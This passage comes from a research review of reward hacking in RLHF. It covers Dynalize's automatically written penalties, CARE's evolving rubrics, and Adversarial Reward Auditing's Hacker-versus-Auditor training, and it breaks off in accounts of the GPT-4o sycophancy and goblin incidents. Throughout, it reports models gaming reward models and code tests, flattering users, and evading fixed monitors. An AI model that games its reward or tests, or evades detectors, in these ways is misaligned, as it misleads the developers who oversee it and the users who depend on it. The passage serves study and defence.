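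$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true reward, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how easily training on an answer changes that answer's own score. If $\gamma$ times the squared gradient is 0.5, an answer overrated by two points loses one point, and an answer underrated by two points gains one.

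They tested the idea in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model and perfectly accurate labels. Under ordinary retraining, the policy first moved towards the best action, then drifted away from it. With the correction, it reached the best action and stayed there. Ordinary retraining was most likely to fail when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Such a model must be wrong somewhere, and correct labels for the policy's latest answers can move its errors without removing them. Larger reward models did much better even without the correction, so the result is less worrying for developers who can afford them.

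Gauthier and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model in which only the last layer could change. A correction that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. A practical version, which estimates the reward model's error from changes in its scores between updates, won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. These results show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was at the start.

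Labels can also lead a reward model to favour an exploit that the labellers themselves dislike. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model so that, on certain prompts, its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, acting as the labeller, preferred the version without the word in 79% of pairs with otherwise similar content. But it still chose the model's better answers, so the reward model learned to favour the word along with the quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to almost 100%. Further rounds of RLHF reduced its use but lost the gains in quality. The set-up is artificial and does not show that ordinary models link quality to a quirk so strongly.

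New comparisons also provide less information about an exploit once nearly every answer contains it. If a share $s$ of the policy's answers contain the exploit, the probability that exactly one of two randomly drawn answers contains it is $2s(1-s)$. This is 50% when half the answers contain the exploit and about 2% when 99% do. If both answers mention "AI", the choice between them doesn't indicate whether the word belongs there. Bai and colleagues worried about a similar loss of variety, so they had crowdworkers compare answers from several versions of the policy at once. Keeping old comparisons also preserves some of the contrast between answers with and without the exploit.

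Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models are still the clearest case of retraining on human comparisons failing to correct a behaviour. The models copied text from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries, so their new comparisons did not train the reward model to score copying lower.

Retraining can correct the reward model and also show what the policy had been exploiting. If an answer's score falls from 2.0 to 1.2 under the new reward model, the old model probably overrated it, so a developer can look for exploits by reading the answers whose scores fell most. However, the developer finds these exploits a round late, and a flattering answer's score will not drop if the labellers liked the flattery.

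## Writing new penalties during training

Retraining a reward model fixes its mistakes one round late. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues described a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties to its score while the policy is still training. A language model looks for exploits and writes the penalties, so unlike hand-chosen penalties, they don't depend on a developer noticing the problem.

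### How the loop works

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 responses from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees each response's score and whether that score was above or below the average for its prompt.
2. The proposer looks for bad habits among the above-average responses, since training already discourages the rest. If it finds a habit under at least two prompts, it writes a penalty with a short title and a description precise enough to check against a single response.
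3. A second pass discards the penalty if an existing one already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty joins the active list each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every response against all the active penalties in one reading.
5. The loop drops a penalty when none of the responses sampled at a step triggers it.

The proposer works in the background, so training never waits for it, and an updated list applies from the next batch. The reward at step $t$ is

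$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $n_t(x,y)$ is the number of active penalties that the judge finds the response has triggered. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the experiments.

Suppose a counselling reply scores 1.3 but opens with "Okay, so" and asks three questions at once, which triggers two penalties of 0.5 each. Its reward is $1.3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.3$. A plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers no penalties keeps its 0.9, so training now favours it.

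Timing matters because the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for 16 responses to the same prompt. If all 16 open with "Okay", the penalty lowers every reward and the average by 0.5, so it has no effect. If a habit is equally common for every prompt and appears in 60% of responses, all 16 responses would share it in fewer than one group in 3,000. At 99%, they would share it in about 85% of groups.

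### Scores on two tasks

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. The first was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The second was to write short stories, with a reward model trained on people's choices between stories. The proposer was GLM 5.2 and the judge was another 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

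The researchers measured counselling quality with the benchmark from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a patient for ten turns, and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For stories they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored out of 100.

| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
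|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In training with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but higher on both benchmarks. Its benchmark scores also fell slightly after peaking, so it may have slowed the hacking without stopping it completely.

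Bounding the reward and hardening the reward model mostly kept quality high for longer, but raised its peak little or not at all. Dynalize raised the peak as well, possibly because its penalties contain information the reward model lacks, namely GLM 5.2's view of what makes poor counselling or a poor story. Some of the gain may come from GLM 5.2's judgement rather than from updating the list of penalties during training. A run with all the penalties in place from the first step would help separate the two effects.

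GLM 5.2 also rated the replies in both benchmarks, which could favour a policy trained to avoid what GLM 5.2 rates poorly. In counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Dynalize's final lead was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the result. The counselling benchmark, MindEval, is not fully independent, though, because three of the five Dynalize researchers also worked on it. About half of the improvement came from one criterion, whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. Dynalize scored 3.66 on it and the reward model alone scored 2.52, while the gaps on the other four criteria were between 0.19 and 0.35.

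The comparison run also had less protection than most RLHF. The researchers used the default loss from a training library made by Prime Intellect. According to *Algorithms*, part of the library's documentation, the KL term in that loss compares the policy with the recent version that generated the responses. This limits each update but does not keep the policy close to its starting model. Dynalize therefore beat training with almost no defence, and the experiment does not show whether it would beat a well-tuned KL penalty, an ensemble or a bounded reward.

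### "Okay" and "galactic"

When the counselling policy trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covered these openings. This was probably the penalty added at step 47, which targets conversational filler before a question and gives "Okay, so" as an example. When the story-writing policy trained on the reward model alone, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

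Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect this pattern, but a proposer that is given 32 responses can. The judge, however, is given only one reply and the conversation before it, so it can't discourage constant use while allowing occasional use, and every flagged reply receives the same 0.5 penalty.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether showing the reward model the repetition would correct the problem. They had the policy write up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones in its input. With training on the reward model alone, the MindEval score still rose and then fell, but it stayed high with Dynalize.

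The proposer found 20 exploits in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling list included menus of options, unrequested lectures on psychology and sentences broken up by dashes. The stories had villains who changed sides after a short speech, and twists in which the hero's guilty secret turned out to have saved lives.

The proposer's instructions mention padding, stacked questions, formulaic openings and endings, and templated structure as typical patterns. The researchers had therefore anticipated formulaic openings, though not the specific word "Okay". Nothing in the instructions suggests instant conversions or hidden heroism, so creative writing is better evidence that the loop can find exploits nobody had listed.

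Once penalised, the most common habits became much rarer but persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active. Some less common habits disappeared within a few steps, and the loop dropped their penalties. A habit can return after its penalty is dropped. For example, the loop added a penalty for excessive length in stories at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

On new counselling conversations, more than 90% of replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone triggered at least one of the 20 penalties, and the average reply triggered more than four. Replies from the policy trained with Dynalize triggered fewer than two on average. This comparison favours Dynalize because its policy was trained against the same penalties and judge used in the evaluation.

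Repetition also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Without penalties, the share of reasoning traces naming the Reddit forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%. Developers who check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would have more formulaic text to read.

### Repairing the reward model with the list

To repair the reward model, a developer would need a list of exploits with examples of each. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. From the responses generated during training, they selected preferred responses that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter according to the original reward model. They paired each with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, so about a third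 of its data targeted known exploits.

The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. The new data had done no general damage, but this result is weak evidence that the repair worked, because some of the exploits became common only under optimisation and an ordinary test set probably contains few of them.

The researchers then trained a policy against the new reward model. Hacking returned. MindEval scores rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than the new reward model alone. This time the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as "mostly different" from those found with the original model.

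The repaired reward model was a fixed defence built on what the developers had learned from an earlier run, and the next policy still exploited it, which is direct evidence for the argument against static defences. One new exploit was extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with just "Night." Much of the first list had penalised wordiness, so the repair may have created this exploit by training the reward model to score short replies higher. Fein and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection in newer public reward models.

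The two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both, and at least four more of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones, including two against restating the patient's words before asking a question. So the repair failed partly because it left some old biases in place, and better data might have removed those. Lists can also differ for reasons unrelated to the repair, since the experiment with four-reply conversations involved no repair and still produced a list that only partly matched the first one.

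No person labelled the new pairs. The judge decided which responses contained exploits, and the original reward model helped choose the preferred ones, so that model's unlisted errors could pass to the new one. This makes the result weaker evidence about iterated RLHF, where people compare the policy's latest answers.

Other attempts at retraining have done better. Bukharin and colleagues added adversarial pairs to their data, which delayed hacking. Beigi and colleagues retrained a reward model on exploits found by a language model trained to attack it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting policy was sycophantic in 43.1% of cases and gamed code tests in 32.3%. Retraining prevented about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy seen with ordinary training, and a little under half of the increase in code gaming.

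One counselling task and one private reward model can show that a repaired reward model may fail again, but not how often. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives some idea of the frequency for rewards based on written criteria. It describes a system that repeatedly attacks and patches the criteria for a task. After the first patch, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. Because this attacker searches for exploits deliberately, the rate in ordinary training could be much lower. Patching still raised the share of tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1% to 33%.

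### Fixed rules and evolving rules

Automatically written penalties predate Dynalize. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to research questions online and had a language model write new criteria at every step. Some were penalties, such as one for copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. The criteria supplied most of the reward, whereas in Dynalize the reward model still defines what a good answer is.

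In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared fixed anti-hacking rules with rules that change during training, which the Dynalize experiments did not do. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on written criteria for each prompt. At each step, a judge compared the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response had exploited a criterion, the judge rewrote the criterion or added a prohibition, and breaking a prohibition reduced the whole reward to zero. If the response had not exploited a criterion, the judge used the difference between the two answers to write a more demanding one.

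In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion required only "a script", so the model returned Python code. The judge then added a rule that the script must be for a broadcast.

With fixed criteria, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 reference answers peaked at around step 100 of 300. Adding two general rules against hacking kept the win rate steadier, but it began to fall after about step 220. With evolving criteria, it was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. This supports the view that fixed rules delay reward hacking and that rules updated during training can work for longer.

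The evolving rules also drew on more information, because the judge could consult GPT-4.1's answers. When Li and colleagues kept only the part that repairs exploited criteria, the win rate stayed fairly stable but levelled off lower. On FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, this version met every instruction 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the fixed rules against hacking. Much of the full method's advantage therefore came from the more demanding criteria rather than from catching exploits.

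Developers can also look for faulty criteria before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes that approach and treats it as a complement to fixes made during training.

### The judge, the weight and rare exploits

Dynalize depends on two language models correctly judging what counts as an exploit, and the proposer works without a reference answer. In *CARE*, people agreed with the system's decisions about hacking 99.1% of the time when it had a reference answer and 67.1% of the time when it did not. Dynalize uses a different model from *CARE* and requires evidence from at least two prompts, so its error rate may be quite different.

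Some of Dynalize's penalties are also debatable. Repeating a patient's words back is a standard counselling technique, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. Dynalize relies on GLM 5.2 to make the clinical judgement of whether a reply repeats too much.

A weak judge can misapply a sound penalty. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models on written criteria, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with a weak judge and by 0.95 with a strong one. Dynalize's check for duplicate penalties is also imperfect. In the run with the repaired reward model, two active penalties both covered asking more than one question, so a reply could lose a full point for that one habit.

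The penalty also has to outweigh the exploit's reward. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which passing the visible tests earned one point and a detected shortcut lost up to $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a detected shortcut still earned at least half a point, while an honest failure earned nothing. The cheating rate was 81% with one detector and 53% with another. With $\lambda$ at 1 and longer training, the first detector eliminated cheating. Baldo and colleagues used 0.5 for both counselling and creative writing, although the reward models' average scores late in training were about 1 for counselling and 11 to 12 for creative writing. If the gaps between responses' scores differed as much, the same penalty was far weaker for creative writing.

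Checking every response adds computation. The judge checked 512 responses at each of 200 steps, or more than 100,000 per run. Baldo and colleagues point out that this approach still avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy.

The loop can respond only to habits common enough to appear in a small sample. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, the chance that it appears under at least two of the 16 prompts is about 4% at each check, assuming it is equally likely under every prompt. At 5% of responses the chance is 47%, and at 10% it is 84%. The proposer must then recognise the exploit as a flaw, which is easier for a repeated opening than for a confident false statement. Occasional dangerous advice could therefore go undetected through many checks. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize cannot prevent an exploit before it appears in the policy's responses, and suggest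 looking for earlier signs in the model's internal representations.

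## Training a detector against a simulated exploiter

Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) trains a detector for exploits before it trains the policy. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker searches for responses that exploit the reward model, while a smaller network called the Auditor learns to recognise them. In the second, the real policy trains on a reward that shrinks whenever the Auditor rates a response as a likely exploit.

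Unlike Adv-RM, which also attacks the reward model in advance, ARA does not retrain it. The Auditor instead gives a reading for every response.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

The reward model condenses a prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, before it outputs a score. The Auditor takes $h$ as input and estimates the probability $A(h)$ that the response is genuine rather than exploitative.

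The Auditor learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}\big[\log A(h)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{suspect}}\big[\log\big(1 - A(h)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda_C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first two terms penalise confident mistakes. If the Auditor gives a suspect response a 90% chance of being genuine, the loss is 2.3; if it gives 10%, the loss is 0.1. The last term, with a weight of 0.1, pulls responses with the same label together in the Auditor's internal representation and pushes the two groups apart. Leaving this term out raised the final policy's rate of code gaming from 18.4% to 26.2%.

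The genuine examples are responses that labellers preferred in the original comparisons. Because labellers sometimes prefer an exploit, Beigi and colleagues also check these examples against a separate measure of quality for each task.

The Hacker starts as a copy of the reference model and maximises

$$J_H = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h)\,\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(H \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

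where $H$ is the Hacker's distribution over responses, $\lambda_A$ is 0.5 and $\beta_H$ is 0.1. A response that the Auditor rates 99% likely to be genuine loses only 0.005 points, while one rated 5% likely loses 1.5. The Hacker therefore has to find responses that score well and also get past the Auditor. The KL penalty discourages it from winning with gibberish.

This objective does not specifically reward exploitation, so an excellent answer would satisfy it too. How often the Hacker gives good answers instead of exploits depends partly on the reward formula. When the researchers trained it on the second stage's reward instead, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because that reward led it to produce more ordinary good answers.

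### Choosing the suspect responses

Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, labelling them all as exploits would mislead the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues filter them by comparing each one with two existing responses to the same prompt, the one labellers preferred ($y_w$) and the one they rejected ($y_l$). For a Hacker response $y_h$, the suspicion score is

$$S = (1 - C)\,G, \qquad G = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_w)}{|\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,|}\right)$$

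$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's internal representation, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It equals 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

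Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response scores 2 and the Hacker's response scores 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the Hacker's response has improved in much the same way as the preferred one, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C$ is 0.1, the extra reward has come from a different kind of change, and $S$ is 1.8.

Unlike a length penalty, this filter has the advantage of needing no description of flattery, padding or any other exploit. But it assumes that the labelled pair shows the right way to improve. If labellers preferred $y_w$ because it was more flattering, a Hacker response with even more flattery would have a $C$ near 1 and pass as genuine. Conversely, if the labelled responses differed only in politeness, a much more accurate answer could look suspicious.

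### Keeping old exploits in the training data

The two networks have to improve at a similar pace, because an Auditor that gets too far ahead gives the Hacker little useful guidance, and one that falls behind misses new exploits. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent responses exceeds 0.5, a sign that the Hacker is evading detection. The Hacker trains against a smoothed copy of the Auditor, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each update.

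An Auditor trained only on the latest responses could stop detecting exploits that the Hacker no longer uses. ARA therefore keeps a replay buffer of up to 1,000 past Hacker responses. A response enters the buffer only if its suspicion score is high and the Auditor still rates it as genuine. When the buffer is full, harder responses replace those that the Auditor now recognises easily. Each round of training mixes responses from the buffer with new ones.

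Cutting the buffer to 250 responses raised the final policy's sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7% and its code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%. Doubling it to 2,000 changed very little.

### Discounting the reward

In the second stage, the policy trains on the gated reward

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

with a KL penalty as well. The power $\gamma$ sets how harshly doubt reduces the reward. Beigi and colleagues used 2 for flattery and padding and 3 for code gaming.

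The first version of their paper shows why a second signal helps. It compares 500 genuine responses with 500 known exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. The reward model barely distinguished the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. Selecting only high scores made some overlap inevitable, but training favours these responses most. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the two groups average ratings of 0.78 and 0.34, where 1 meant likely genuine. The Auditor's averages were 0.82 and 0.19.

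With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response with exactly those average figures earns $0.91 \times 0.82^2$, or about 0.61, and an exploit with exactly those average figures earns $0.89 \times 0.19^2$, or about 0.03. The genuine response therefore earns about twenty times as much as the exploit, although the two were nearly tied at 0.91 and 0.89 before the second factor was applied.

Multiplication lowers an exploit's reward only if its score is positive. An exploit that scored −1 would earn about −0.04 after gating, so the Auditor would raise its reward by detecting it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would need to put them on a positive scale before using the gate.

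### Results against other defences

Beigi and colleagues tested three exploits separately. For flattery, they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. For padding, they measured the length of summaries and their overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L). For code, they used GPT-4 to judge whether programs gamed the visible tests, and ran hidden tests to measure how many programs worked. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

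| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 22.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 24.1 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 23.5 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 23.6 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 24.3 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
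| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 24.1 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 23.9 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 23.8 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 25.0 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA prevented about 93% of the increase in sycophancy that ordinary PPO caused, and 73% of the increase in code gaming. The KL penalty alone prevented 41% and 25%. ARA also kept almost all of PPO's gain in helpfulness, which every other defence reduced by at least six points. Results on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B followed the same pattern.

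In the coding experiment, gaming fell by 38.5 percentage points compared with PPO, but the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 1.3 points. The policy mostly replaced cheating with failures that a developer can see. That is an improvement, but it gives little support to the first version's statement that suppressing exploits redirects training towards real problem-solving.

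Beigi and colleagues chose ARA's settings for the best overall trade-off on these same three tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. But even the worst results when they varied the settings of the contest between Hacker and Auditor one at a time, 43.0% for sycophancy and 29.6% for code gaming, were no worse than those of the best rival defence.

### The data and the detector

The retrained reward model in the table learned from the Hacker's responses through ordinary preference training, and the policy then trained against it without an Auditor. Any improvement over PPO must therefore come from the Hacker's data, and any further improvement under ARA must come from how ARA uses that data.

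Most of the reduction in hacking came from retraining the reward model with the Hacker's responses added to its training data. Retraining lowered sycophancy by 24.5 points, and the Auditor lowered it by another 6.7. For code gaming, retraining accounted for 24.6 points and the Auditor for 13.9. A developer who could run only the retraining stage would still reduce hacking substantially.

The Auditor made a bigger difference to helpfulness. The policy trained against the retrained reward model scored 70.4, nearly nine points below PPO, while ARA scored 78.6. One likely reason is that retraining can shift the reward model's score for any response, whereas the gate cuts rewards mainly where the Auditor detects exploitation.

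The Hacker appears to find a more useful kind of exploit than Adv-RM does. Adv-RM misses errors that its two reward models share, but the Hacker can find such errors because it attacks only one model. Retraining on the Hacker's responses lowered sycophancy by 4.5 points more than Adv-RM did, and code gaming by 4.1 points more.

### A contest that ends before training

Beigi and colleagues present ARA as an answer to static defences, but it adapts only in its first stage, when the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's changing responses. The Auditor stays frozen throughout the second stage, so ARA is static while the real policy trains.

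They freeze the Auditor for two reasons. It was already trained against an opponent that learned to evade it, so they expect it to withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. Freezing it also keeps the reward stable, because a changing Auditor could disrupt the policy's learning.

Stability is a good reason, but the other argument depends on the Hacker having already explored the kinds of response the policy will produce. The policy's KL coefficient was 0.05, half the Hacker's, which lets it drift further for the same gain in reward. Its learning rate was also half the Hacker's, which would slow the drift. Neither setting guarantees that the policy will keep to the kinds of response the Auditor has seen.

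Once the Auditor is frozen, the gated reward is another fixed proxy. An exploit that scores 0.89 and gets a confidence of 0.9 from the Auditor would earn about 0.72, more than the 0.61 for the genuine response in the earlier example, so training would favour it. The Hacker searched for such responses and the replay buffer kept them in the Auditor's training data, which should make them rarer, but the defence cannot correct any that remain.

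Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that fixed monitors can lose accuracy when policies train against them. The fixed detector in *hacktrace*, however, remained accurate as the policy changed, and strong penalties based on it cut the share of passing programs that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. That detector was trained on a very large set of labelled examples of the shortcuts it needed to catch.

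Other methods continue the adversarial training while the policy trains. Wang and colleagues describe one, APO, in which the reward model and the policy take turns adjusting to each other without fresh human labels at each step. APO is closer to an adaptive defence than ARA, but it loses the stable reward that Beigi and colleagues wanted.

ARA still addresses part of their criticism of older defences. The Auditor's confidence is an explicit warning signal for each response, and a developer could monitor it during training. As with InfoRM's distance penalty, though, this signal is a weaker check once it is part of the reward.

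### Exploits the Auditor has not seen

Beigi and colleagues knew all three exploits before they built ARA. They did not tell the Hacker to flatter or pad, but they chose tasks where those behaviours were known to appear, measured only those behaviours, and tuned the gate separately for code. They also found that the Auditor needed about 25 million parameters to detect padding, 35 million for flattery and 50 million for code gaming. Choosing tasks, measures and settings would be harder for an exploit that nobody had identified.

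The experiment closest to a test of novelty trains an Auditor on one exploit and checks whether it recognises another. The table shows the Auditor's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen genuine response a higher confidence than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Auditor trained on | Detects flattery | Detects padding | Detects code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
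| Padding | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on flattery detects padding almost as well as one trained on padding, and the reverse is also true. Detection is not much better than chance when an Auditor trained on flattery or padding is tested on code gaming, or vice versa. In a map of the reward model's internal representation, flattery and padding occupy nearly the same region, while code gaming forms a separate cluster. An Auditor can therefore detect an unfamiliar exploit if the reward model represents it much like a familiar one.

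The test may be harder than the problem a developer would usually face, because moving from conversation to code changes the task as well as the exploit. An Auditor might do better on a new exploit in its usual kind of conversation, but the experiments did not test this because they did not hold back one exploit within a single task.

Auditors transferred between code and conversation also had a weak effect on trained policies. In the first version's experiments on Llama-2-7B, an Auditor trained on flattery lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but the KL penalty alone lowered it to 48.5%. An Auditor trained on padding did worse than the KL penalty, at 51.6%. ARA's second stage includes its own KL penalty, which could account for the entire reduction in code gaming. In the other direction, an Auditor trained on code lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, compared with 58.3% for the KL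 penalty alone.

Transfer between flattery and padding was much more useful. An Auditor trained on padding reduced sycophancy to 42.1%, close to the 38.4% achieved by one trained on flattery. A single Auditor trained on all three exploits nearly matched those trained on one each, with 39.2% sycophancy and 21.4% code gaming. One detector can therefore cover several known exploits, though it cannot be relied on to catch a very different one.

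### Exploits spread more easily than detectors

The exploits transferred readily between tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on code and then tested it in conversation. Its sycophancy rate was 58.7%, compared with 36.2% for the starting model, although its training had never rewarded flattery. A Hacker trained on flattery gamed 28.3% of code tasks, up from 4.2%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found narrower transfer, with models that learned to cheat in one coding exercise also cheating on other programming problems, though less often on the harder ones.

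Learning to cheat at code can make a model more sycophantic, but an Auditor trained on code is poor at recognising sycophancy. A fixed detector trained on code may therefore miss this side effect.

A detector that covers only some exploits may also push a policy towards the rest. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three loopholes. When the model was exploiting them in about 40% of its programs, they closed two and continued training. Sixty steps later, it used the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its programs, depending on which one they had left open. They did not use an Auditor, but an Auditor that recognised only two of three exploits would create a similar incentive.

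When the researchers closed every loophole by switching to a complete set of tests, exploitation fell to 3% of programs. After 80 steps they brought back the original tests, and the model returned to sustained hacking within 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. A defence can therefore suppress an exploit without removing the model's readiness to use it, so a policy trained with ARA might need the gate throughout training.

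There is some evidence that detectors can transfer better when they read the policy instead of the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the average internal state of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model when it was reasoning towards a cheat with its average state when it was declining to cheat. The difference gave a direction associated with hacking. While the model worked, they measured how far its internal state extended along that direction and capped it at a threshold.

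The direction came from coding transcripts, but using it also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks, without a significant loss of capability. A model's decision to take a shortcut may look similar across tasks even when the exploits a reward model has to score are very different. The method was also easier to keep accurate than ARA's Auditor, because it was applied to a model that had already been trained and no policy was trained against it.

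### Recovering exploited features after training

ARA prepares its detector before the policy trains. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finished policy and works out what its training rewarded by reversing the formula for the optimal policy. If a response has become much more common than under the reference model, its reward was probably high.

They train a network to pick the finished policy's response from a set that also contains four responses by the starting model. To do this well, the network must give high scores to whatever training encouraged. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the reward models used in training. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits each score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any response.

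To find the exploited features, the researchers compare each feature's contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward and its average contribution on the hacked examples is more than two standard deviations above normal. For padding, this flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats. The flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. Retraining the policy with a penalty on those features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

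This approach needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, which ARA's Hacker would generate for itself. To label them, the developer must already know what hacking looks like on the task, and by then the flawed policy has finished training. A new exploit could still appear among the recovered features, since they reflect whatever training rewarded, but without examples a person would have to read through the features to find it.

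## Exploits that reached users of deployed models

Two exploits got through OpenAI's training and review and reached people using ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. From late 2025, several newer models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) give the fullest accounts.

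OpenAI did not disclose in either account whether it was using a KL penalty, an ensemble, a bounded reward or a monitor for outliers, so the incidents aren't evidence that a particular technical defence failed. The accounts do describe which checks missed the exploits and what eventually caught them.

| | Flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| When it appeared | GPT-4o update of 24–25 April 2025 | After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, possibly earlier |
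| Checks that missed it | Test sets and a trial with users | Evaluations and training metrics |
| First warning | Expert testers, before release | User complaints and a safety researcher, after release |
| What established the problem | Two days of monitoring after release | A comparison of training outputs with and without the words |
| Patch | New system prompt, then a return to the old model | Instruction not to mention creatures |
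| Change to training | Promised new weighting of user feedback | Removed a reward signal and filtered data |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

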